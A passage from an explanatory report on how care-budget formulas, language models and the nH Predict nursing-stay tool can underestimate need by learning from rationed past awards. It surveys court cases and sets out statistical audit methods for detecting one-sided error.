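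Until a replacement tool is ready, each person's budget stays at its highest level since July 1, 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This protects people from cuts and also affects the records that a future tool might learn from. Spending under these budgets may show needs that the old limits hid, but if someone's budget was always too low, even its highest past level could be too small.

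### Arkansas, Florida and England

The dispute in Arkansas began when the state stopped relying on nurses' judgment to set hours of attendant care (help with daily tasks) for adults with physical disabilities. In January 2016 the state began using Resource Utilization Groups, a classification that sorts people by their assessment answers. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, federal officials had approved the new program on the understanding that the state would adopt an objective tool.

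People who lost hours alleged that the switch had cut their care by an average of 43% and that the remaining hours would not meet their needs. In 2017 the state supreme court upheld an order that temporarily stopped the reductions for the plaintiffs (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, summarized by Justia). In May 2018 a lower court found that the public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the change, and barred the state from using the classification to set anyone's hours until it had adopted the rule properly.

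The state could not go back to having nurses set the hours, because a federal official told it that year that it "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state adopted the formula again through an emergency rule, and the lower court held it in contempt. The state supreme court overturned the contempt order in 2019. At the time, the program served 8,800 people, and the formula had reduced hours for many of them, according to the newspaper.

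These rulings don't establish whether Arkansas's formula inherited an old shortfall. The 43% compares the new hours with the nurses' awards, which were also records of care provided and could have been too low or too high. Sorting people into groups doesn't determine their hours, because someone still has to assign hours to each group. A state could base them on past use, a study of how long care takes, or the amount it wants to spend. The classification was also a fairly weak guide to the use of personal support in Ontario. Sinn and colleagues report that a home-care version explained only 21.4% of the variation there, compared with 37.3% for total use of home care.

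Florida's iBudget formula sets how much money people with developmental disabilities receive for services. In September 2013 the state agency won a case that questioned the formula's accuracy (WFSU, *Judge Backs State Disability Agency In Funding, Policy Fight*, 2013). By December 2014 it faced an appeals court ruling that could cost up to $120 million to carry out, and was looking for a version of the formula that "matches more individuals' needs" (WUSF, 2014). One critic said the agency probably had a conflict of interest because it both ran the assessments and controlled the money. If so, budget pressure could affect a formula's inputs as well as its label.

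More recent events in Florida suggest that low spending does not always reflect a lack of money. Patrick's *Errors and denials*, a report for the television station FOX 13, describes thousands of severely disabled children waiting years for home-based care while the agency returned unspent funds to the state. In 2025, legislators asked why the agency had recommended returning $360 million. If a model were trained on the agency's spending, its data would show little or nothing spent on a child on the waiting list, even though the money existed. An analyst who looked only for budget limits would miss this cause of underestimation.

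English councils' resource allocation systems can also be based on past provision, as the one in the *KM* case was. The UK Supreme Court's condition is that the council must then cost the actual services. This could expose a shortfall carried over from past awards, but only if the official starts from the person's needs. If the official instead adjusts the services to fit the system's indicative sum, the average of past awards still determines the final budget.

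### Inherited shortfalls, mistakes, cuts and missing notice

Several faults can reduce a person's award, and a court can correct one while leaving the others in place. Ruth, the invented stroke patient who needs 20 hours of home care a week, might lose hours at several stages:

| Stage | Ruth's weekly hours |
|---|---|
| Need | 20 |
| A formula fitted to past awards sets her hours | 12 |
| The assessor ticks the wrong box | 10 |
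| The agency cuts every award by 10% | 9 |
| The letter gives no reason for the reduction | 9 |

The first drop, of eight hours, is inherited underestimation. The second is a mistake about her that could just as easily have raised her hours, and the third is a deliberate cut. The uninformative letter doesn't change the number, but it makes the other faults harder to find. If a court ordered only a better letter, Ruth would still get 9 hours. Correcting the form as well would give her 10.8, and also reversing the cut would bring her back to 12. No one could find the other eight hours from the case unless someone had measured her need independently.

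The American cases mostly concerned the later stages. Idaho's assessors copied scores by hand from page to page, and the state built its tool from badly matched records. Boise State Public Radio's *Judge Halts Idaho Medicaid Cuts After ACLU Lawsuit* (2014) reports that budgets also fell when the state cut the program in 2011, and that a 2014 injunction restored about $16 million. Because the state introduced a new tool at the same time as the cut, it is hard to say how much of the loss each caused. The 2018 Arkansas ruling was about notice, so a properly announced formula with the same hours would have satisfied it.

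Courts have good reason to concentrate on these faults. Judges can see whether a letter explains a reduction or whether a record has a matching number, but they have no independent measure of what thousands of people need. When they step in, they usually restore what people had before. The interim remedies in both Idaho and Arkansas used past awards as the safe level, which is understandable in an emergency. But a formula would have learned from those same awards, so returning to them cannot correct a shortfall they already contained.

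### The case for formulas

The alternative to a formula is often an assessor's judgment, which also has faults. Sinn found that in Ontario, the region where a client lived strongly influenced whether a fuller assessment led to more or less care, although measures of need mattered most. A common formula can stop two people with the same answers from getting different amounts because of where they live or who assessed them. The federal officials who refused to let Arkansas return to nurses' discretion called professional discretion "subjective". That is fair, but a subjective award may still be closer to a person's need than one set by a formula.

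A written formula is also easier to check than a caseworker's unwritten habits. Ontario's software lets regions compare the hours they award to people in the same group, which can show where something other than patients' needs is affecting those hours. In Idaho, a judgment reproduced in Justia's *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* gives participants the right to inspect and copy the models, software and data behind their budgets. But people need to see more than the arithmetic, and in the earlier dispute, the state was willing to share the manual while the company that owns the assessment was not.

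Some families like having a budget they can control. The mother of a woman who had worked at Walmart for 20 years told WFSU that Florida's iBudget let her quickly arrange a temporary job coach when her daughter was about to lose her mentor. Under the old system, the agency had to approve everything far in advance.

None of these advantages makes the amounts right. A formula that gives everyone 60% of what they need is still consistent, and removing differences between assessors also removes the extra hours a generous assessor might have given. An agency can keep most of the advantages by using a formula to group people and flag unusual awards, while setting the hours for each group from evidence other than its past spending.

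### Language models

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read a whole care record or a written request for help instead of a form with fixed boxes. They could also pick up attitudes about who deserves help from their training text. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tested 14 models for such attitudes, using 600 invented requests for money for medical care, rent or education. The requests explained the hardship in different ways. For example, a person behind on rent might have been laid off, quit a job to look for a better one, or been fired for missing shifts because of drinking.

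In one task, the models divided $10,000 among several applicants. Applicants whose troubles had an outside cause received an average of $469 more than those whose own choices had led to their troubles. That second group received $691 more than applicants with a stigmatized cause such as alcoholism. Within the stigmatized group, applicants who said they had taken steps to recover received $795 more than those who did not. Differences by race were much smaller. The average gap between White applicants and others was $121 when the requests also differed in other ways, and $36 when only the names differed.

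Surveys in Western countries find that the public makes similar judgments, and Lukk concludes that the models reproduce them. The benchmark did not include human judgments of the same requests, so it can't show whether the models were harsher or more lenient than people would be. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which their developers have since replaced, but the pattern appeared across all the companies' models, and the larger ones tended to follow it more closely than the smallest.

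The test shows that awards can depart from need because of perceived blame, with two people who owe the same rent receiving different amounts. It isn't evidence that the models inherited underestimates from budgets, because the requests resembled crowdfunding appeals and included no records of past awards. The total was also fixed at $10,000, so the models could give one person too little only by giving someone else more, and the test could not detect a general shortfall.

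Rickman's 2025 study compares the summaries that language models write of men's and women's care notes. A summary that played down a woman's difficulties could lead an assessor to award her too little. But a comparison between men and women can't show whether a budget caused the difference or whether both groups' needs were understated. To test whether the budgets behind past awards affect a model's recommendations, a researcher could give the model the same person's notes twice, once with past cases from a well-funded agency and once with similar cases from a poorly funded one, and see whether the recommended hours changed.

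## Predicted nursing-home stays used to end coverage

The formulas in Ontario and Idaho helped decide how much care people got, but predictions can also affect how long care lasts. The most disputed example is nH Predict, which estimates how many days a patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, usually after a hospital stay. The US company naviHealth uses it to help manage care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. NaviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought the company the next year. Patients suing UnitedHealth allege that it uses the tool to stop paying for care they still need. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has decided who is right.

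### What nH Predict estimates

UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest description of the tool in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The tool estimates the length of stay, how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and later caregiver help they will need, and how likely they are to return to the hospital. The company says only that the tool relies on "past experience". In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the plaintiffs cite reporting by the news outlet STAT and allege that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar people in a database of six million patients.

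NaviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists. They use the estimate to plan the patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care, and to help decide when to review whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. A coordinator can extend coverage at a review but can't end it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors. Medicare covers a stay only if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only in a skilled nursing facility. According to UnitedHealth, the medical directors apply this standard to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

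Even on the company's account, the estimate could affect how long coverage lasts, because a shorter estimate may lead to earlier or more frequent reviews. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose each review has a 10% chance of wrongly ending coverage for someone who still needs care. A patient who has two reviews before recovering has a 19% chance of losing coverage too soon, while a patient who has four has a 34% chance. The risk could rise this way even if no medical director saw the estimate. UnitedHealth says coordinators set review dates by their own clinical judgment, so the real effect would depend on how closely they follow the tool.

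### Why past stays may be too short

If nH Predict bases its estimates on the length of past stays, those estimates match need only when past patients left because they no longer needed the facility. But patients also leave because they die, return to the hospital or run out of money, or because their insurer stops paying. If the database contains many stays that insurers cut short, the tool will tend to underestimate how long new patients need to stay. This is an inference from how such a tool works, and no court has found that it happened.

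Suppose ten similar patients each need 30 days. Six stay for 30, but the insurer stops paying for the other four after 18, and they go home. The average recorded stay is about 25 days, so a model that predicted this average would underestimate their need by about 5 days. If the insurer then made 25 days the limit for everyone, the average could keep falling, as it did in the home-care example, where each year's average became the next year's limit.

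The size of the error would also depend on what the database counts. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, broke a leg and ankle in May 2022, at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing-home care from July 1 to July 20, and his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for almost a year until he died, according to *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023). A database of covered days would record a stay of 19 days, while one that included privately paid care would record about a year. Neither figure shows how much care he needed, because UnitedHealth may have stopped paying too soon, and a family can buy more care than Medicare's standard calls for.

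An insurer knows which stays ended when it stopped coverage, so it could record one of them as "18 days or more" instead of 18, as Eren and Maglaras did for sold-out flights. But this could overestimate how long patients need to stay if medical directors mostly end coverage for those who have recovered fastest. Past stays can also be too long, because a facility that earns more from a longer stay has a reason to keep someone who could go home. An outsider can't tell which error is larger without the data.

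### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The estates of Lokken and Dale Tetzloff sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota on November 14, 2023. Tetzloff had a stroke at 74, and his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth stopped paying after 20 days, resumed after his wife won an appeal, and stopped again after 40. In April 2024, eight plaintiffs filed the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), with seven claims under state law. They seek to represent everyone who lost benefits in the same way. Joanne Barrows and Susan Hagood had made similar allegations about the same tool in December 2023, in a *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against Humana, another large insurer.

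UnitedHealth Group's latest reply is its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The table compares the main allegations with the company's position and the court's.

| The plaintiffs allege that | UnitedHealth's reply | The court's position |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment in coverage decisions | Denied; only physicians refuse coverage | Undecided |
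| Staff had to keep stays within 1% of the estimate or risk discipline | Denied | Undecided; related staff records ordered |
| More than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal | Denied; appears to describe the whole market | Undecided |
| The company issues a new denial when a patient wins an appeal | Denied | Assumed true for one early ruling only |

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota issued that early ruling, *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), in February. Patients normally must finish Medicare's appeals process before suing, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge John Tunheim excused them, partly because paying later can't make up for care a patient has missed. He also accepted that appeals would be futile if, as the plaintiffs allege, UnitedHealth answers every successful appeal with another denial and pays the few claims that reach the last stages. A judge must treat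 factual allegations as true at this point in a case, so the ruling doesn't establish that UnitedHealth does these things.

Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, leaving breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. He could decide those two by reading UnitedHealth's insurance documents, which promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about care. The case is therefore mainly about who or what made the decisions, and a win for either side would not show whether nH Predict's estimates were too short.

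In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The court's *Order* (2026) also covers the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, government investigations, and reviews of the tool by the company's internal AI board. Some of the documents go back to 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare practices before and after UnitedHealth adopted the tool. But Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because they were not relevant to the contract claims. An outsider would need the data to find out whether insurers had cut short the stays in the database.

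UnitedHealth had until April 29 to produce tens of thousands of documents, according to Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The dispute then turned to damages. In their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid for their insurance because UnitedHealth did not provide the review it had promised. UnitedHealth wanted to use the filed-rate doctrine, which can block damages claims over prices a company has filed with a regulator. On September 1, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed it to add that defense and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts. UnitedHealth filed its new answer three days after the ruling. The court had not yet certified the case as a class action, so it remained a suit by the named plaintiffs.

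### The alleged 90% error rate

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict has "a 90% error rate". This widely repeated figure comes from a later paragraph of the complaint, where the plaintiffs say that more than 90% of denials are reversed through the company's internal appeals or by federal administrative law judges. It is a reversal rate for denials, not a measure of the model's errors. The plaintiffs make this claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove, and cite no source.

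The 90% must refer only to denials that patients appealed, because the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would reconsider the other 9,980. Those 9,980 may have been right more often than the appealed denials, if patients with strong cases were more likely to appeal. They may also have been wrong more often, if the sickest patients were least able to appeal. Based on appeals alone, the true share of wrong denials could fall anywhere in a very wide range.

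The 0.2% figure is doubtful because the plaintiffs took it from a report on plans sold in the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces in 2021, which are a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage. The wording of the 90% claim also leaves out part of the appeals process. The plaintiffs describe two rounds of review by an independent organization before a case reaches a judge, but they don't mention reversals or defeats in those rounds. Lokken's family appealed more than once and lost.

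A reversal doesn't prove that the original denial was wrong. The reviewer may have seen new records, or the patient may have got worse. The plaintiffs also weaken their own use of the 90% figure by alleging that UnitedHealth pays late-stage claims to keep them out of court, because some reversals would then reflect legal tactics instead of a judgment about need.

Even a perfect count of wrong denials would not give nH Predict's error rate. The tool also makes estimates for patients who keep their coverage, and a medical director can make a bad decision even when the estimate is accurate. Measuring whether the tool's estimates are too low or too high, and by how much, would require comparing them with the number of days patients needed, for a representative sample of all patients.

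### Denials and appeals across Medicare Advantage

Better appeal figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, cites 2023 figures on prior authorization, in which an insurer decides whether to cover care before the patient receives it. Wendell Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, but the figures come from the health research organization KFF. Insurers made nearly 50 million decisions that year and denied 3.2 million requests, or about 6%. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

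People appealed about 384,000 denials and won more than 300,000 of those appeals, while about 2.8 million denials went unchallenged. The appeal rate was therefore about 60 times the plaintiffs' figure of 0.2%. The successful appeals are good evidence that insurers often refuse care that they or an outside reviewer later approve. They are weaker evidence about nH Predict because they cover every insurer and many kinds of care. They also concern requests for new care, whereas the main dispute over nH Predict is about ending stays that have already begun. UnitedHealth says its coordinators have not used the tool for prior authorization since May 2023.

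Traditional Medicare made fewer than 400,000 such decisions in 2023, about one for every hundred people it covers, compared with nearly two per person in Medicare Advantage. This difference doesn't establish that need is underestimated, because Congress wanted private plans to control costs and some of the care they refuse may be unnecessary. But more reviews create more chances to refuse care that someone needs.

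In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee published *Refusal of Recovery*, an investigation of how Medicare Advantage insurers deny care after a hospital stay. Elkins cited it in the March 2026 order, writing that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care "more than doubled" after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing supports the plaintiffs' suspicion, and Elkins gave it as a reason to release older documents. But UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's reviewers and software together, so it's unclear which of them caused the increase. The denial rate also seems to cover rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where naviHealth doesn't use the tool, according to evidence from UnitedHealth that Elkins accepted. The increase could also mean that UnitedHealth had previously approved too much care, although a rise this large would need a good explanation.

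### Targets for staying close to the estimate

Potter, citing STAT, reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. The plaintiffs allege that the company disciplined or fired employees who departed from the projections, even when patients needed more care. UnitedHealth denies these allegations. Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce records since November 2017 on how care coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined, which should help establish whether the allegations are true.

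A 1% margin leaves very little room for judgment. On a projected stay of 20 days, it is about five hours. If naviHealth applied the target to an average instead of to each patient, a coordinator with 50 such patients would have a total margin of 10 days. One patient who needed two extra weeks would exceed it, unless others left early.

Such a target would also make the records unreliable for checking the tool later. Suppose a group of patients needs 24 days, but nH Predict projects 18. If staff meet the target, the average stay will be between 17.8 and 18.2 days. The tool will look accurate to within 1%, although its projection is 6 days short, and a new model trained on those stays will learn to predict 18 again. If the tool instead projected 30 days, staff who followed it would keep these patients 6 days too long, and the records would make 30 days look correct.

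Staff disagreement would also go unrecorded. A coordinator who thinks a patient needs another week may not extend the stay for fear of missing the target, and the file then shows an 18-day stay with no objection. An auditor who counted how often staff departed from the projections would find few cases and might conclude that staff agreed with the tool. To interpret the low count, the auditor would need to know what happened to staff who disagreed.

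Some disagreement would still appear in records that naviHealth's managers don't control, such as appeals, private payments and the notes of people who treat the patient. The plaintiffs say that when UnitedHealth ended Lokken's coverage, his physical therapist was still noting weakness and reduced mobility. Those notes are better evidence of unmet need than a coordinator's file, but they aren't conclusive, because the nursing home had a financial interest in a longer stay.

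## How to detect one-sided error

A model can pass every routine accuracy check and still give everyone too little. Its signed error has two parts, and the usual checks cover only the first:

estimate − need = (estimate − label) + (label − need)

The same equation holds for averages. Suppose an agency has always paid for 60% of the care people need. Ann, Ruth, Carl and Dan, the invented applicants who need 16, 20, 24 and 28 hours a week, would have 9.6, 12, 14.4 and 16.8 hours on file. The table shows how a model that predicts those recorded hours perfectly would score on three common checks.

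| Check | Against the label | Against need |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 0 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Pairs of people in the right order | 100% | 100% |
| Average estimate as a share of the average target | 100% | 60% |

Ranking scores such as AUC measure the second row. The third row is a simple calibration check of whether people with an estimate of 12 hours have 12 hours on average. Developers can usually fill in only the middle column, where the model looks perfect. The model also ranks people perfectly by need, so even a ranking score based on true need would not reveal this shortfall.

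If labels differed from need only by random noise, the second part of the error would average out to zero. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel suggest in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) that people often assume this. When the difference isn't random, leaving out some inputs can make a model better at predicting the real quantity. In a care model, one such input could be a client's district, because it helps predict how tight the budget was.

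Some methods look for faulty labels using only the training data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* proposes checking whether a model is worse at telling cases apart in a disadvantaged group, which would be expected if that group's labels are worse. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested an automated check that could detect which group had the faulty labels and the direction of the errors, but the check became less sensitive when the model had learned the errors. A model trained on years of rationed awards is likely to have learned such errors.

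Moon and colleagues observe that audit frameworks for public-sector algorithms mostly compare errors or scores between protected groups, which would miss a shortfall that everyone shares. Independent audits of any kind are scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found little evidence on how deployed public-sector systems behave. It examined five years of real decisions at a public employment agency, but it too looked for disparities between groups. Evidence about the gap between label and need has to come from outside the label, and there are several possible sources.

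### Comparing people with equal scores

The most direct test requires each person's score and a reference measure of need, for everyone or for a random sample. Obermeyer and colleagues used this test in their 2019 audit of the spending model and explain the calculation in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. The auditor sorts people into bands by score, averages the reference measure for each group within each band, and plots the results with error bars. If one group has greater need at the same score, the model underestimates that group's need relative to the others'. To detect errors that come from budgets, it makes sense to compare tightly funded districts with generously funded ones, in addition to comparing races or sexes.

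The bands should group people by score rather than by need. Suppose two clients have identical forms, but one needs 16 hours and the other 24. The best a model can do is give both of them 20. An auditor who grouped clients by need would find the model 4 hours too low for the high-need client and 4 hours too high for the low-need one, although it is exactly right on average. Any model with incomplete information will seem to underestimate the neediest people, which may explain part of what Meredith and colleagues found on the busiest hospital wards. Grouping by score avoids this problem and can still reveal underestimation caused by a limit on hours. In the earlier example of a 20-hour limit, people with a score of 20 needed an average of 30 hours.

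To find out whether the scores are too low for everyone, the auditor needs a reference measure in the same units as the score. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, a framework for testing clinical models before hospitals use them, define a "group need gap":

gap = average score − average need

A negative gap is supposed to mean that the model underestimates need. But the score runs from 0 to 1, and the framework's example of a need measure is a rescaled count of illnesses, so the gap depends on how the count is rescaled. Suppose a group's average score is 0.3 and its members average three illnesses. Dividing the count by 10 gives a need of 0.3 and a gap of zero. Dividing it by 6 gives a need of 0.5 and a gap of −0.2, twice the framework's limit. The sign of the gap is therefore little evidence of whether the model underestimates absolute need, unless the score and the need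 measure are in the same unit, such as hours a week.

Bellibatlu and colleagues set three sensible conditions for a reference measure. It must not depend on the label or its underlying data, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of service use, and it must come from outside the model's data pipeline. They suggest nurses' acuity scores and triage levels as examples. But these scores and levels can also vary with crowding and with a ward's wish for more staff.

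Evaluators can also choose a reference measure by starting from the decision the model informs. For an emergency department, Obermeyer and colleagues asked physicians and experienced nurses which critical conditions they would not want to miss, then searched for those conditions in diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes. By this standard, the existing triage index detected these conditions much better in White than in Black patients.

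### Reference measures with the same bias

A reference measure may have an error of its own:

measured error = (estimate − need) − (reference − need)

Suppose a model gives Ruth 12 hours of care when she needs 20, an error of −8 hours. If an assessor who is used to the agency's budget says she needs 14, the measured error is −2 hours. If her family asks for 26 and that is used as the measure of her need, the measured error is −14 hours.

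Diagnoses are a common reference measure, but only people who see a doctor get them. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured how much illness goes undiagnosed, using data on 186,449 people in UK Biobank. This research project took blood from all participants when they joined, whether or not a doctor had asked for a test, so the researchers could identify people whose results were in the disease range but whose medical records showed no diagnosis or treatment.

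| Result in the disease range for | No record when they joined | Of those, recorded within five years | Fewer cases found by a model trained on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% | 23% |
| Anemia | 62% | 31% | 29% |

The last column compares two models, one trained on recorded diagnoses and the other on the blood results. Each model chose a tenth of the people without a record to be tested. For anemia, it took 15 tests to find each case with the first model and 11 with the second.

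The choice of reference measure also affected which model looked better. For anemia, the researchers compared a model trained on blood results with one trained on diagnoses over the next five years. The first did better when they judged both against blood results, but the second did better against later diagnoses. An auditor who relied on later diagnoses would therefore have chosen the model that was worse at finding anemia.

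The records sometimes missed more illness in advantaged groups. Among people with anemia-range results, 45% of those from the most deprived areas already had a record, compared with 34% of those from the least deprived. The figures were 57% for non-white participants and 36% for white participants. An auditor who assumed that poorer people's illness is always under-recorded would have corrected the anemia data in the wrong direction.

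A single blood result isn't a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide that a borderline value doesn't need one. That probably explains some of the missing records but not all, because only 24% of people with a second abnormal result for anemia had a record within a year of it. The participants were healthier and less deprived than the general population, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

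*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) proposes recovering a true quantity from a biased record using other measures that the source of the bias doesn't affect. For home care, one such measure might be a timed walking test that a researcher gives to everyone in a random sample. The number of community nurse visits would be unsuitable because the same shortages could reduce both the visits and the hours of care.

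Comparing two imperfect measures isn't enough to detect one-sided error. Benitez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust, in *How Large are the Classification Errors in the Social Security Disability Award*, compared US disability benefit decisions with whether applicants considered themselves disabled. They estimated that about 20% of the people who received benefits were not disabled, and that about 60% of those refused were disabled. But they assumed that the errors in each measure canceled out on average, which rules out one-sided error, so their estimates can't be used to test for it.

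### Harm after a low score

If a model underestimates need, some people with low scores should later come to harm that more care would have prevented. To test this, an auditor needs records of scores, awards and later events such as falls, emergency admissions, moves to a nursing home and deaths, including records for people the agency refused. The auditor then compares people who had low scores with similar people who received more care. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 people with scores below five hours a week have a serious fall within a year, compared with 50 of every 1,000 similar people in a better-funded district. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the 30 extra falls suggest that some people needed more care than they got, but they don't show how many more hours they needed.

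Illness can distort the comparison, as hospital stays may have done in Sinn's study of Ontario clients. Unpaid help can also hide an underestimate. If Ruth's daughter gives up a job to look after her, Ruth may never fall, and her 12 hours will look sufficient in the records. Few people come to harm from an unnecessary hour of help, so an auditor who used only this test could find underestimates but would almost never find overestimates.

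Another sign of unmet need is how far a condition has progressed when it is first recorded. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) use such markers to correct the predictions of risk models for diseases that get worse without treatment. Patients remain undiagnosed until their symptoms are bad enough to be noticed, so a group that is usually sicker at diagnosis may have been diagnosed late. A care agency could similarly compare the severity of people's disabilities at their first assessment. If people from one district are more severely disabled, they may have gone without help for longer, or the district may have more strokes and other sudden illnesses.

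### Comparing generous and strict budgets

If two offices give different awards to people with the same needs, at least one of them is not matching need. To measure how much of this difference a model would learn, an auditor can train one model on each office's records and run both on the same clients. Suppose the model trained on the more generous office's records gives 500 clients an average of 16 hours of care, and the other model gives them 12. Because both models were run on the same clients, the 4-hour gap comes from the records. The test requires both offices to use the same assessment form, and ideally a record of each office's budget.

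Real differences in approval and denial rates can be very large. According to NBER's *Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process*, officials approved 65% of disability benefit applicants in New Hampshire in 2000 but only 31% in Texas. Approval rates also changed over time, from a low of 29% in 1982 to a high of 52% in 1998. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, found that insurers' denial rates for admission to skilled nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%.

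Applicants may also differ between offices and over time. A strict office may discourage people with weaker cases from applying, and a recession can bring in applicants who would otherwise be working. Comparing assessors within one office is often more reliable if each new case goes to whoever is free, because strict and lenient assessors then see a similar mix of people.

Even a clean comparison doesn't show which office is right. Sixteen hours might be too generous, or the right figure might be 20, which would make both offices too strict. Following the clients for a year would help. If those who received 16 hours had fewer falls and emergency admissions than those who received 12, 12 was too few for at least some of them. The comparison will also find no difference if all offices are equally short of money.

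### Awards bunched at a limit

The easiest test requires only a list of past awards. The auditor counts how many people received each number of hours and checks whether unusually many received the maximum. Suppose the limit is 20 hours, and 60 people received 17 hours, 55 received 18, 50 received 19 and 400 received 20. If the pattern had continued, about 45 people would have received 20 hours, so about 355 people would probably have received more without the limit. The auditor can't tell from the list how much more those people needed.

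A pile at 20 hours may have little to do with the budget, since assessors like round numbers and providers sell care in shifts of fixed length. Similar piles at 10 and 15 hours would point to these causes. The best check is a change in the limit. If the agency raises it to 24 hours and the pile moves to 24, the limit was almost certainly the cause. Assessors can also round borderline cases up to the maximum, so some people in the pile may be getting more than they need.

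A model may still underestimate need even if the awards it was trained on don't pile up at one amount. An agency that gives everyone 60% of what they need will have a smooth spread of awards.

### What appeals reveal about other denials

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the denials, and reviewers reverse 80. Even if every appeal decision was correct, the 900 denials that nobody appealed could all have been right or all wrong:

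lowest share wrong = 80 / 1,000 = 8%

highest share wrong = (80 + 900) / 1,000 = 98%

According to the watchdog's 2026 figures, patients and providers appealed 18% of denials for nursing-facility admission, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. By the same calculation, between 17% and 99% of all denials were wrong.

To narrow the range without new data, an auditor has to make an assumption about the cases nobody reviewed. *Hidden Tails* (2026) limits how far the odds of an outcome in the hidden cases can differ from the odds in the visible ones, much as Chen, Jin and Qin did for days when a shop had sold out. In the example, the odds that an appealed denial was wrong are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. If the odds for the other denials differ from these by at most a factor of four, they lie between 1 to 1 and 16 to 1. The table gives results for different limits.

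| Odds may differ by a factor of | Unappealed denials that were wrong | All denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 50% to 94% | 53% to 93% |
| 20 | 17% to 99% | 23% to 97% |
| Any amount | 0% to 100% | 8% to 98% |

The data can't determine the right factor. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for getting an exact answer instead of a range. Among people with the same recorded facts, whether the outcome is visible must be unrelated to what the outcome is, and every kind of person must have some chance of having a visible outcome. Appeals probably fail the first condition, because patients and doctors know things about a case that aren't in the file. The same caution applies to fairness figures, and *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) tests how much they could change if the missing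 outcomes could take any value.

A random re-review narrows the range much further. Suppose independent clinicians examine 100 of the 900 unappealed denials, chosen at random, and find that 20 were wrong. That suggests about 180 wrong denials among the 900, and 260 among all 1,000, or 26%. Allowing for chance in the choice of cases, the plausible range is about 20% to 34%, which is 14 percentage points wide instead of 90.

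The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did something similar with real denials. Reviewers examined a random sample of 247 requests that 15 large insurers had refused to authorize in one week of June 2019. An estimated 13.3% met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). Within three months, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these wrongful denials.

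An earlier report by the same office found that insurers reversed about 75% of appealed denials in 2014–16. Those odds of 3 to 1 are roughly 20 times the odds of a wrongful denial in the random sample, which were about 0.15 to 1. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different years and the earlier one includes refusals to pay for care already given. But it suggests that patients mostly appeal the strongest cases, and that a factor of 4 could be far too small. A wrongful denial rate of 13% is still serious, since it came to an estimated 1,631 requests in that one week.

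### Reassessing a random sample

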